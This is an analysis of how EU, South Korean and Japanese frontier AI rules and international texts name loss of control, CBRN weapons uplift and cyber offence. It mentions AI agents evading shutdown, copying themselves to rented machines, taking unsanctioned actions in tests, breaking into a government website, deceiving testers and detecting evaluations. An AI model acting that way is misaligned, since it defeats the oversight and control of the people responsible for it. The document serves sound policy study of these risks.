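# How EU, Korean and Japanese frontier AI rules name loss of control and weapons risks

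## The three dangers and the texts compared

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer. The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have rules or official guidance for these models, in texts that range from statutes to voluntary guidelines and government plans. A developer active in all three places must work out from their wording what to test for. The wording matters most for three dangers that could kill many people or disable essential services: humans losing control of a model, a model helping someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a model helping someone attack computer systems.

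### Loss of control, CBRN uplift and cyber offence

Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) run its servers, then orders it to stop. The agent has already copied itself to a rented machine, and the copy keeps working. The company has lost control of the model even though nobody gave it a malicious instruction.

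That definition follows the EU's Code of Practice, but other writers define the term more narrowly or more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that kept running for a day after the shutdown order and then stopped would meet the Code's definition but not the review's. The review also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe concerns ranging from a model rapidly copying itself out of its developer's systems to the gradual disempowerment of humans.

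*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A developer required to assess the risk of loss of control would look for signs like these, although an unsanctioned action is not yet a loss of control, because the people running the test may still be able to stop the agent.

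The second danger is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone to do harm, compared with what they could do without it. For example, someone with no laboratory training might try to grow a dangerous germ and find that the cultures keep dying. A model would give this person uplift by working out from a photograph what went wrong, but almost none by repeating a textbook page.

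Researchers measure this with uplift studies, which compare people using a model with people who have, for example, only the internet. They can rarely test weapons-making directly, since such a study may itself breach security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Instead, they use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes mixed results, with earlier studies finding little or no effect and a later one finding substantial help. It also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. That test measured the model's knowledge rather than uplift, which is whether a novice could turn that knowledge into a weapon.

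The review's chapter covers only biological and chemical weapons. "CBRN" also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, and "CBRNE" adds explosives. A text that mentions only biological weapons therefore covers only part of the weapons danger.

Cyber offence is the use of a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or to carry out attacks. A criminal group might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's patient-record software and write code to exploit it, then lock the records until the hospital pays. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion.

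Cyber offence, the use of a model to carry out attacks, is easily confused with the security of the model itself. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must protect those models and the facilities around them from cyberattack, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a ZDNet Korea article on the spread of frontier AI rules. Sentences about either subject will contain the word "cyberattack", so a word search cannot tell them apart.

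A single event can also fit more than one danger. The same article reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. This was cyber offence if a person sent the agent there, but a warning about control if the agent went beyond its instructions. The Australian government cited agents that act outside their instructions as a reason for its planned safety law.

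### The harms that AI laws more often list

Much AI regulation addresses more familiar harms, such as a hiring system that marks down women, a chatbot that reveals someone's medical history, a fake video of a candidate that circulates before an election, or an AI-enabled medical device that misreads a scan. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar list of "high-impact" areas, which includes checking who qualifies for public services and assessing school students. The wording here follows the translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

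Two counts give a rough idea of which risks AI governance texts cover most. Researchers at MIT had a language model rate about 1,000 AI governance documents, most of them proposals from the US federal government, by the risks they cover. AI systems' own security weaknesses, poor performance, privacy and lack of transparency were among the most covered. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which maps a catalogue of risks onto existing frameworks, finds the broadest coverage for bias and fairness, for privacy, and for security and misuse. Neither count measures how often texts name the three dangers. The category "security and misuse", for instance, could include both the theft of a model and the use of a model to help a thief.

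The lists reflect a difference between risks that come from how a system is used and risks that come from what a model can do. An inspector can find unfair hiring by looking at how one employer uses one system. A model gains the ability to help with a weapon during training, and that ability passes into every product companies build on the model. Schwab and colleagues point out that it is not visible in any single application. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A law that addresses uses could regulate a school's grading tool in detail without requiring anyone to check whether the underlying model could help someone poison people.

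Still, the familiar lists do not exclude the three dangers. A law that protects "life and physical safety" arguably covers a nerve-gas attack. How much such general wording covers depends partly on the kind of document it appears in.

### Where a text can name a danger

A statute is the firmest place to name a danger, because a legislature has passed it and an authority can enforce it. The EU's equivalent for AI is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. A danger named only in a recital helps explain what a developer's duty covers if an article imposes that duty.

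South Korea's executive writes several levels of rules under the country's AI statute. The law firm Baker Botts describes the full hierarchy as act, decree, notices and guidelines. The decree makes the Act's general duties workable, for example by defining which systems they cover. Ministerial notices specify what to document, when to file it and how to manage risks. Guidelines add methods, checklists and sample forms, but they are not binding. Draft notices are not binding either, however precise their wording.

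The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official page on the EU's code, describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies may sign and then follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that declines to sign still has every duty under the Act and must prove compliance in some other way.

A government plan directs ministries and agencies rather than companies. A company cannot breach it, but can read it as a forecast of future policy or funding.

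Precisely worded provisions are not necessarily binding. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI were mostly in guidance and strategy documents, "where precision carries the least consequence". Anyone comparing wording therefore also has to record whether it comes from binding law, guidance or a strategy document.

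### The three regimes, their dates and their thresholds

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market, according to the Commission text in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses.) As adopted, the Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion calculations, to train a model. The Commission can amend that threshold without a new statute, so the current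 figure may differ. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. Article 32 contains the safety duty for very large systems. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes these as systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. A system must also use the most advanced AI technology and raise concern about broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. All three conditions still applied on 14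 November 2026, when 김 listed them. The ministry's notice on how to carry out the duty was still a draft in August 2026. The Act may also be amended. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the national AI strategy committee decided on 6 November to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Defence and national security, which the Act leaves out, are to get separate legislation.

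Japan enacted its AI promotion law in May 2025. Article 18 provides for a national AI Basic Plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025. The government intended to update the plan every year for the time being, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), and the second plan followed in July 2026. The title of Chapter 3 in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) refers to measures that "the Government" should implement. Japan sets no compute threshold for frontier models. Its advice to developers appears in voluntary guidelines for business and in guides from the country's AI safety institute.

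The same model can be treated differently in each jurisdiction. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside South Korea's Article 32 duty. Japan sets no numerical threshold.

### Five degrees of naming

A five-step scale makes the texts comparable. The example sentences in the table are invented. All but the first are about the same danger, biological weapons, so they differ only in how they name it.

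| Degree of naming | What the text contains | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing that could reach the danger | "Operators shall tell users that they are talking to an AI system." |
| General wording only | Broad words that could cover the danger | "Operators shall reduce risks to life and physical safety." |
| Named as a task for government | The danger, with a public body as the one to act | "The police will train officers to investigate biological attacks planned with AI." |
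| Named in guidance to developers | The danger, with advice to developers | "Developers are encouraged to consider whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon." |
| Named as a risk developers must assess | The danger, with a duty on developers | "Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon." |

Each danger gets a separate degree in each text. If a text mentions a danger more than once, the highest degree counts. A voluntary code gets the top degree if it requires signatories to assess the danger as their way of complying with a binding law, though companies that have not signed have no obligations under the code itself.

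The scale ranks how clearly a text tells developers about a danger, and a text that ranks lower can have more legal force. If the hypothetical duty to reduce risks to life were in a statute, an authority could enforce it, whereas a developer could ignore the encouragement to consider biological weapons without breaking any law. But the general duty leaves the developer to decide whether "risks to life" includes a stranger's use of the model to make a weapon, and the developer may decide wrongly.

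A keyword search misleads most in the middle of the scale. "Providers shall assess whether a model could enable cyberattacks" and "The police will strengthen their response to cyberattacks that use AI" name the same danger with the same word. But the first gives a company a task before release, while the second describes police work, which may begin only after an attack. Harder cases fall between these two. For example, "The ministry will prepare guidance for developers on cyberattacks" mentions developers but gives the task to the ministry, so it counts as a task for government until the guidance exists.

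Verbs need as much care as subjects, especially in translation. Cooley writes that Korean operators of high-impact AI "must also make efforts to assess" its effect on fundamental rights. A duty to make efforts to assess is weaker than a duty to assess, so a translator who omits "make efforts" overstates the duty. Japan's Cabinet Office labels its English versions of the Basic Plans provisional and refers readers to the Japanese for accuracy.

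## The international wording all three governments endorsed

By the end of May 2024, the EU, South Korea and Japan had all backed international texts that together mention loss of control, CBRN weapons and cyber offence. South Korea's AI Basic Act, Japan's AI promotion law and the EU's Code of Practice all came later. The EU was finishing its AI Act while these texts were appearing, and Recital 110 uses similar wording. All three governments therefore had these terms available when they wrote their domestic rules.

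### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, and the EU also takes part. Japan chaired it in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on advanced AI. One result was the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code), which is separate from the EU's Code of Practice. It contains eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced systems. The European Commission published the text on its website on 30 October 2023. The page, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), describes the code as "voluntary guidance".

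In Action 1, the G7 asks developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. Developers should test the system at several points, especially before release, with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for the tests to cover.

The first item is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, such as the ways AI systems can "lower barriers to entry" for developing, acquiring or using weapons (uplift). The wording mentions non-state actors only as an example, so it also covers help to a government's weapons programme.

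The second item is "offensive cyber capabilities". Its examples are "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", which correspond roughly to finding the flaw in the hospital's software, writing code that exploits it and running the attack. The G7 adds that such capabilities can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system", an allowance it does not make in the CBRN item. Action 6 separately covers protecting the model itself from theft and intrusion. The Hiroshima Code therefore separates attacks that use a model from attacks on the model, two meanings of "cyberattack" that a word search cannot distinguish.

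There is much less on control. The only relevant item concerns models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". It would cover an agent that copies itself to a rented machine, but not one that stays where it is and disables the shutdown command, or one that behaves well only while testers are watching. A developer could therefore test thoroughly for self-replication and never check whether its staff can switch the model off. The item is also too broad in one respect, because it applies even when the developer has permitted the copying or training, and developers often use one model to help train another.

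Two other phrases in the Hiroshima Code do not refer to loss of control, although they could be read that way. The health and safety item mentions a system's capacity to "control physical systems", meaning a model's control over machines rather than people's control over the model. Action 4 asks organisations to share information about attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards, but in international AI policy that term means the people and organisations that build or run AI systems.

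The commitment is also weakly worded, since organisations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate". On the five-step scale, CBRN weapons and cyber offence therefore count as named in guidance to developers. Self-replication is the only loss-of-control risk named at that level.

The EU and Japan backed the Hiroshima Code as participants in the G7, whose leaders welcomed it in a joint statement (G7, 2023). On 1 December 2023, the G7's digital ministers endorsed the wider package that includes the code (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*).

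South Korea is not a member of the G7, which issued the Hiroshima Code, and came to the process later. It was among the first members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan's prime minister launched on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) calls the group a "voluntary framework" of countries that support the spirit of the process. That is weaker than endorsing a text, but South Korea explicitly supported the Code on 21 May, at the leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of South Korea, Japan, the EU and eight other countries backed "the operationalisation of" the Code, which means putting it into practice.

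### The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including Japan and South Korea. The declaration expresses shared concern in a few sentences, while the Hiroshima Code lists items for developers to test.

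The governments did address control in those sentences, warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the match between what a model pursues and what people want from it. The governments' wording is broader than self-replication and would cover the agent that disables its shutdown command. But the declaration gives no examples, so a developer couldn't learn from it what to test.

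In the declaration, the governments were "especially concerned" about misuse and control problems in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", but they did not mention weapons. Misuse in these domains includes making a biological weapon or hacking a hospital's computers. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are covered only by a general reference to "catastrophic" harm, whether deliberate or not.

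South Korea had a larger role in the next text because it co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit with the UK. Ministers from 27 countries, including South Korea and Japan, and an EU representative issued the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May. It describes two "severe risks" in some detail.

The first is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The word "meaningfully" sets a threshold, which a model would not reach by repeating a textbook page. The item is narrower than its counterpart in the Hiroshima Code because it omits radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only help to non-state actors.

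The second is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A developer could test capability, or what the model can do, by ordering it to slip past a monitoring program and seeing whether it succeeds. Testing propensity, or what the model tends to do, would mean giving it an ordinary task and seeing whether it tries to slip past the monitor anyway. The ministers' examples are circumventing safeguards, manipulation and deception, and replicating or adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". The Hiroshima Code does not include this condition about approval.

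Operators can also lose control of an AI agent that does not evade oversight in the sense of the ministers' examples. For instance, they would temporarily lose control of an agent that placed orders faster than any employee could cancel them, even if it hid nothing and resisted no one.

The Seoul statement does not name cyber offence. The phrase "malicious adversarial attacks" appears in a passage on how well a model's safeguards withstand attack. Only general wording, such as "the full spectrum of AI risks", could cover a model that helps criminals break into computers.

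| Danger | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Self-replication only | "Issues of control", without examples | Evading human oversight, with examples |
| CBRN weapons | All four kinds | Misuse in biotechnology; no mention of weapons | Chemical and biological |
| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, and operational use | Misuse in cybersecurity, without detail | General wording only |
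| Main addressee | Developers | Governments | Governments |

By mid-2024, a government could find exact wording for all three dangers, but only by combining texts. The Hiroshima Code is the best source on weapons and cyber offence, and the Seoul statement is the best on loss of control. A government that borrowed only from the Hiroshima Code would have little on loss of control, perhaps partly because the Code, unlike the Seoul statement, is addressed mainly to developers.

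### Later summits and the revised Hiroshima questionnaire

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement, from the AI Action Summit (2025), contains no thresholds and names none of the three dangers. Its signatories, again including the EU, Japan and South Korea, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The only specific AI risks they agreed to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as false or misleading content.

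The declaration from New Delhi a year later is even less specific about risks. At the AI Impact Summit (2026), 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency endorsed a text that refers to "potential security aspects" and "industry-led voluntary measures". Governments at Bletchley had called a deeper understanding of frontier risks and of ways to address them "especially urgent", whereas the New Delhi text says only that understanding the security aspects "remains important". The need to satisfy more countries may explain some of the weaker wording, but the United States and China endorsed both texts, so their presence alone does not rule out stronger language.

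The G7 digital ministers kept more of the vocabulary in their declaration of 29 May 2026, which recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for "malicious cyber activities" and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They left out nuclear weapons, which the Hiroshima Code includes, and did not mention losing control of a model, although the phrase "design flaws" could perhaps cover it. South Korea attended as an invited country, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. But the declaration gives the G7 ministers' position, so it is not evidence that South Korea endorsed the wording.

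South Korea supported a statement on the global economy that the G7 leaders issued at their Evian summit in June 2026. In it, the leaders asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information-sharing in light of recent developments in frontier models. This request is for officials and includes no advice to developers. The statement does not mention weapons or loss of control, but that means little given its subject.

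The clearest strengthening came in the questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses to collect company reports on how they apply the Hiroshima Code. The original version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked in open terms how an organisation defines and classifies risks, so a company could answer by discussing bias and privacy without mentioning weapons.

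In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, released on 28 May 2026, a company can tick a box to report that it has set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The examples given for these thresholds are CBRN, cybersecurity attacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities". Other questions cover controls on AI agents, such as the ability to interrupt a series of actions, override an agent's permission to use tools or withdraw its authority. These controls are much closer to directing, modifying and shutting down a model than anything in the Hiroshima Code.

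A box on a form is still a weak instrument, since a company can leave it unticked and complete its report. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks that a company has answered every question but not whether the answers are right, and it does not treat a listing as proof of compliance. The OECD's launch announcement (2026) describes changes to the questionnaire but none to the Hiroshima Code, although the G7 leaders promised in 2023 to keep the code under review.

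### What endorsement commits a government to

All of these texts are political statements rather than treaties, so a government that endorses them has no legal duty to copy their wording into a statute. The Hiroshima Code also allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing its actions. At Bletchley, the governments agreed to build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal systems.

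The Seoul statement goes furthest, because the ministers recognised their own role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models. But a government could reasonably claim to have done this by passing a law with a general duty to manage risks to life and safety. The statement does not require that law to mention biological weapons or the evasion of oversight.

The ministers also cited agreements that do bind states, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. These require member states to outlaw private production of chemical and biological weapons, with or without AI. A person who uses a model to produce nerve gas is therefore probably committing a crime in any of the three jurisdictions, but that does not mean the model's developer had to test for that use before release.

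A government that signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 knew about models that evade human oversight, so ignorance cannot explain why a law it passed afterwards omits them. Its drafters may have thought general wording was enough, left the detail to a lower-level text or decided against a duty, and the omission alone is not enough to tell which. Officials may also cite an endorsed statement to argue that "risks to life" includes weapons uplift, but they cannot penalise a developer for ignoring the statement itself.

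The wording has domestic authority over developers only if a government puts it into a text of its own, and it then has the same force as that text. Japan, for example, has reused the Hiroshima Code in guidance that is advisory, not binding.

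## The European Union: from "systemic risk" to four named risks

The articles of the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to manage "systemic risk". The articles define this term in general terms and do not name any of the three dangers. A recital gives examples, and the voluntary Code turns some of these into named risks that its signatories must always assess.

### Systemic risk in the Act

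Article 55 sets four duties for developers whose models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks and their sources. They must report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack, which is separate from cyber offence.

How far the duty to assess and mitigate extends depends on Article 3(65), which sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

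- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products.

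The general wording covers a new model that, unlike older ones, can coach an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, the foreseeable harm is to public health and public security, and every product built on the model may offer the same help. But the developer has to work this out for itself, and one that thinks of "safety" mainly as accurate medical answers may never test for nerve agents.

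Loss of control fits the definition less directly, because an agent that ignores a shutdown command does not necessarily harm anyone by doing so. The developer would have to consider what the agent might do next, such as disrupt a payment network, before the risk clearly qualified.

Recital 110 makes both arguments easier to make. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same phrase governments used at Bletchley. It lists CBRN risks, including lower barriers to developing or using weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy, which later became the centre of a dispute over the Code.

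The legislators wrote in the recital that international approaches had identified a "need to pay attention to" these risks, without saying that each one is a systemic risk. But the list comes straight after an account of what makes systemic risks grow, so the legislators almost certainly meant its items as examples of systemic risks.

A recital cannot create a duty, but it can support one reading of an unclear article. If a developer argued that "public security" did not include chemical weapons, the AI Office could cite Recital 110. The EU's Court of Justice has long held, however, that a recital cannot justify reading an article against its clear wording. A risk that plainly failed one of the conditions in Article 3(65) would therefore not become a systemic risk because it appears in the recital.

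On the five-step scale, the Act's articles therefore rate only as general wording for all three dangers, though the recital makes that wording much firmer.

### The four parts of Appendix 1

Under Article 56 of the Act, codes of practice should cover the type and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers these in Appendix 1 of its Safety and Security chapter. The appendix has one part each for types, nature and sources, and a final part listing the specified systemic risks.

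Appendix 1.1 takes its five types of risk from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds examples, including major accidents, disrupted infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories must draw on these examples when they compile their own list of possible risks.

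Appendix 1.2, on the nature of systemic risks, repeats the Act's conditions as "essential characteristics" and adds six contributing characteristics. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities or its reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. An engineered disease could have all six, while a biased hiring model would probably have fewer, because its harm builds up through many separate decisions and does not depend on a small group of attackers.

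Appendix 1.3 covers the sources of risk, mainly a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). For example, the agent that copies itself to a rented machine needs the ability to copy itself (a capability), an inclination to do so without being told (a propensity), and an internet connection with a means of payment (affordances). A developer could reduce the risk by changing any of the three.

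Three non-exhaustive lists contain 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. The first list begins with offensive cyber capabilities and CBRN capabilities. The CBRN entry also mentions "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", which might cover conventional explosives. All three lists include sources of loss of control, such as the capabilities to evade human oversight and to recognise an evaluation, the propensities to seek power and to collude with other models, and the level of human oversight.

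The capabilities listed as sources of risk include handling images and using tools, which nearly every frontier model can do. Finding one of them is relevant to a developer's assessment but does not necessarily mean the model is dangerous.

Appendix 1.4 names four specified systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory uses the other three parts of Appendix 1 to compile its own list of possible risks and decides which of them are systemic. It then adds the four specified risks regardless, so a signatory that sees no sign of a weapons risk in its model must still assess that risk under the Code. All three dangers therefore rank at the top of the five-step scale, as risks developers must assess, although only signatories have accepted the list.

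### How the Code defines CBRN risk

The Code's definition begins with risks from "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". "Enabling" means that the model helps somebody else, and the definition does not limit who that is. The ministers in Seoul wrote only about help to non-state actors, whereas the Code's "malicious actors" could include a government's weapons programme. An accident can happen without a malicious actor, for example if a chemist at a legitimate company follows a model's bad advice and releases a toxic gas.

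The next sentence describes uplift without using the word. A model can significantly lower the barriers to entry, which mostly concerns novices, or significantly increase the potential impact, which mostly concerns people who already have the skills. For example, a trained team might be able to make a toxin without AI, but a model might still show it how to harm many more people. A developer that ran uplift studies only with novices would miss this second kind of uplift.

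The drafters do not define "significantly", and the definition gives no baseline, so a developer must decide whether to compare the model with a textbook, an internet search or another company's model. The choice could change the result, because a model might add a lot to what a novice could find in a library but very little to what the same person could get from a rival chatbot.

The help can come at any of six stages: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution or use. It can concern "weapons or materials", so advice on obtaining a radioactive source would count even if nobody had built a device. The definition leaves out explosives, so it covers CBRN rather than CBRNE.

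In its July 2025 press release on the Code, the Commission gives chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk. The Code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber offence.

### How the Code defines loss of control

The definition refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of the three abilities is enough. For example, engineers who could switch a model off but found that further training no longer changed how it behaves would have lost the ability to modify it. "Reliably" also sets a high standard, since a shutdown command that works nine times in ten is not reliable.

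The text refers to "humans" rather than "the developer". If thieves steal a model, its developer cannot shut down their copy, but the thieves can, so under a literal reading this is not a loss of control. The same applies when a company publishes its model for anyone to download. The Code instead lists theft as a source of risk, under the name "model exfiltration".

The EU Code of Practice then lists, in far more detail than the Hiroshima Code, behaviours from which the risk "may emerge". Some concern the model's goals: misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to goal modification, and power-seeking. Others concern what the model does to itself or to other systems, such as self-replication, self-improvement, and creating or improving AI without human direction. The list also includes deception and "self-reasoning", which includes a model's ability to reason about itself or to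 detect when someone is testing it.

These behaviours are possible causes of loss of control, but the definition does not require them. An agent that places orders faster than employees can cancel them may show none of these behaviours, yet it fits the main definition because its operators can no longer direct it reliably. Evading human oversight, which is central to the Seoul statement, appears only among the capabilities in Appendix 1.3 and not in the definition. This probably makes little difference, because humans cannot reliably direct a model that successfully evades oversight.

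Unlike the definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence, this one has no threshold such as "significantly" or "large-scale", so a customer-service bot that froze for a minute would technically meet it. Such a case should still be excluded, because where there is doubt, signatories must interpret Appendix 1 in light of the probability and severity of harm and of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

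Two slower dangers fall outside the Code's definition of loss of control or are borderline cases. One is "passive" loss of control, which comes from over-reliance on AI and could happen even if every model involved had a working off switch. The other is AI research that moves too fast for anyone to check. A company's staff who use models to build the next one in weeks instead of a year are still directing each model. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, but the definition mentions only AI that creates or improves other AI "autonomously".

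### How the Code defines cyber offence and manipulation

The cyber definition covers help with "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". No "or" separates the two adjectives, so on a strict reading an attack must be both. That would exclude a million crude phishing emails and an expert break-in at one small law firm. An attack on a single hospital is harder to classify. The definition mentions critical systems, but only as an example of a target for large-scale sophisticated attacks, so targeting one would not be enough by itself.

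The second sentence of the definition makes a strict reading less plausible. Like the CBRN definition, it covers significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they achieve. Its examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and "attack scaling". A model that let thousands of unskilled people each break into one small firm would lower the barriers and scale up the attacks, even if no single attack was large, so a cautious developer would test for this.

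Unlike the Hiroshima Code, the definition makes no allowance for defensive work. However, a bank's own security team is not a "malicious actor", and the EU Code's recitals encourage developers to reduce risks without removing useful abilities, with biomedical research as the example.

The CBRN and cyber definitions both depend on the word "enabling", which fits a person using a tool. It fits less well when an agent breaks into a website on its own initiative, because the agent is carrying out the attack itself rather than helping someone else do it. A signatory could assess that case under loss of control, or under both loss of control and cyber, since the Code allows types of risk to overlap.

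Harmful manipulation, the fourth specified risk, concerns persuasion, deception or personalised targeting that distorts what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. A model deceiving the engineers who test it would fit better under loss of control, which has "deception" among its listed causes.

### How six risks became four

The list changed considerably over eight months. The first draft, of November 2024, listed six systemic risks in a few lines each. It defined loss of control as the inability to control powerful autonomous models and set no minimum scale for cyber offence. The final list omits two of the six, large-scale illegal discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research.

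The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues in December 2024, cut the list to five by moving automated AI research into a broader category called "loss of human oversight". This category included the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI research and so lead to unpredictable developments, a concern that is much less prominent in the final definition. The draft also limited cyber offence to large-scale sophisticated attacks. For CBRN, it mentioned lower barriers to entry and attacks, and the final text adds greater impact and accidents.

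The drafters also explained how they chose the risks. Besides the Act's own conditions and the nature of the harm, they used three practical tests. Major international frameworks had to recognise the risk, and the drafters' first example was the Hiroshima Code. Developers had to be able to assess the risk at the level of the model. Someone, such as a developer or a research group, had to have shown that this assessment was possible. These tests favour weapons and cyber offence, which frontier companies were already testing for. A risk that companies had neglected would be less likely to pass, however serious it was.

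In a note added to the second draft, the AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. "Systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that do not sign the Code, so the Office suggested that parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines, which would have given non-signatories an official list too. The list stayed in the Code. The guidelines that the European Commission prepared to accompany it instead cover when a model is general-purpose, when it has systemic risk, and who counts as its provider.

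The biggest change came with the third draft, dated 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Discrimination moved from the main list to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", which also included privacy and other rights risks. In the final text of July 2025, the drafters replaced that appendix with the examples in Appendix 1.1.

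| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified risk |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified risk |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Specified risk |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Not listed separately | Source of risk |
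| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Specified risk |
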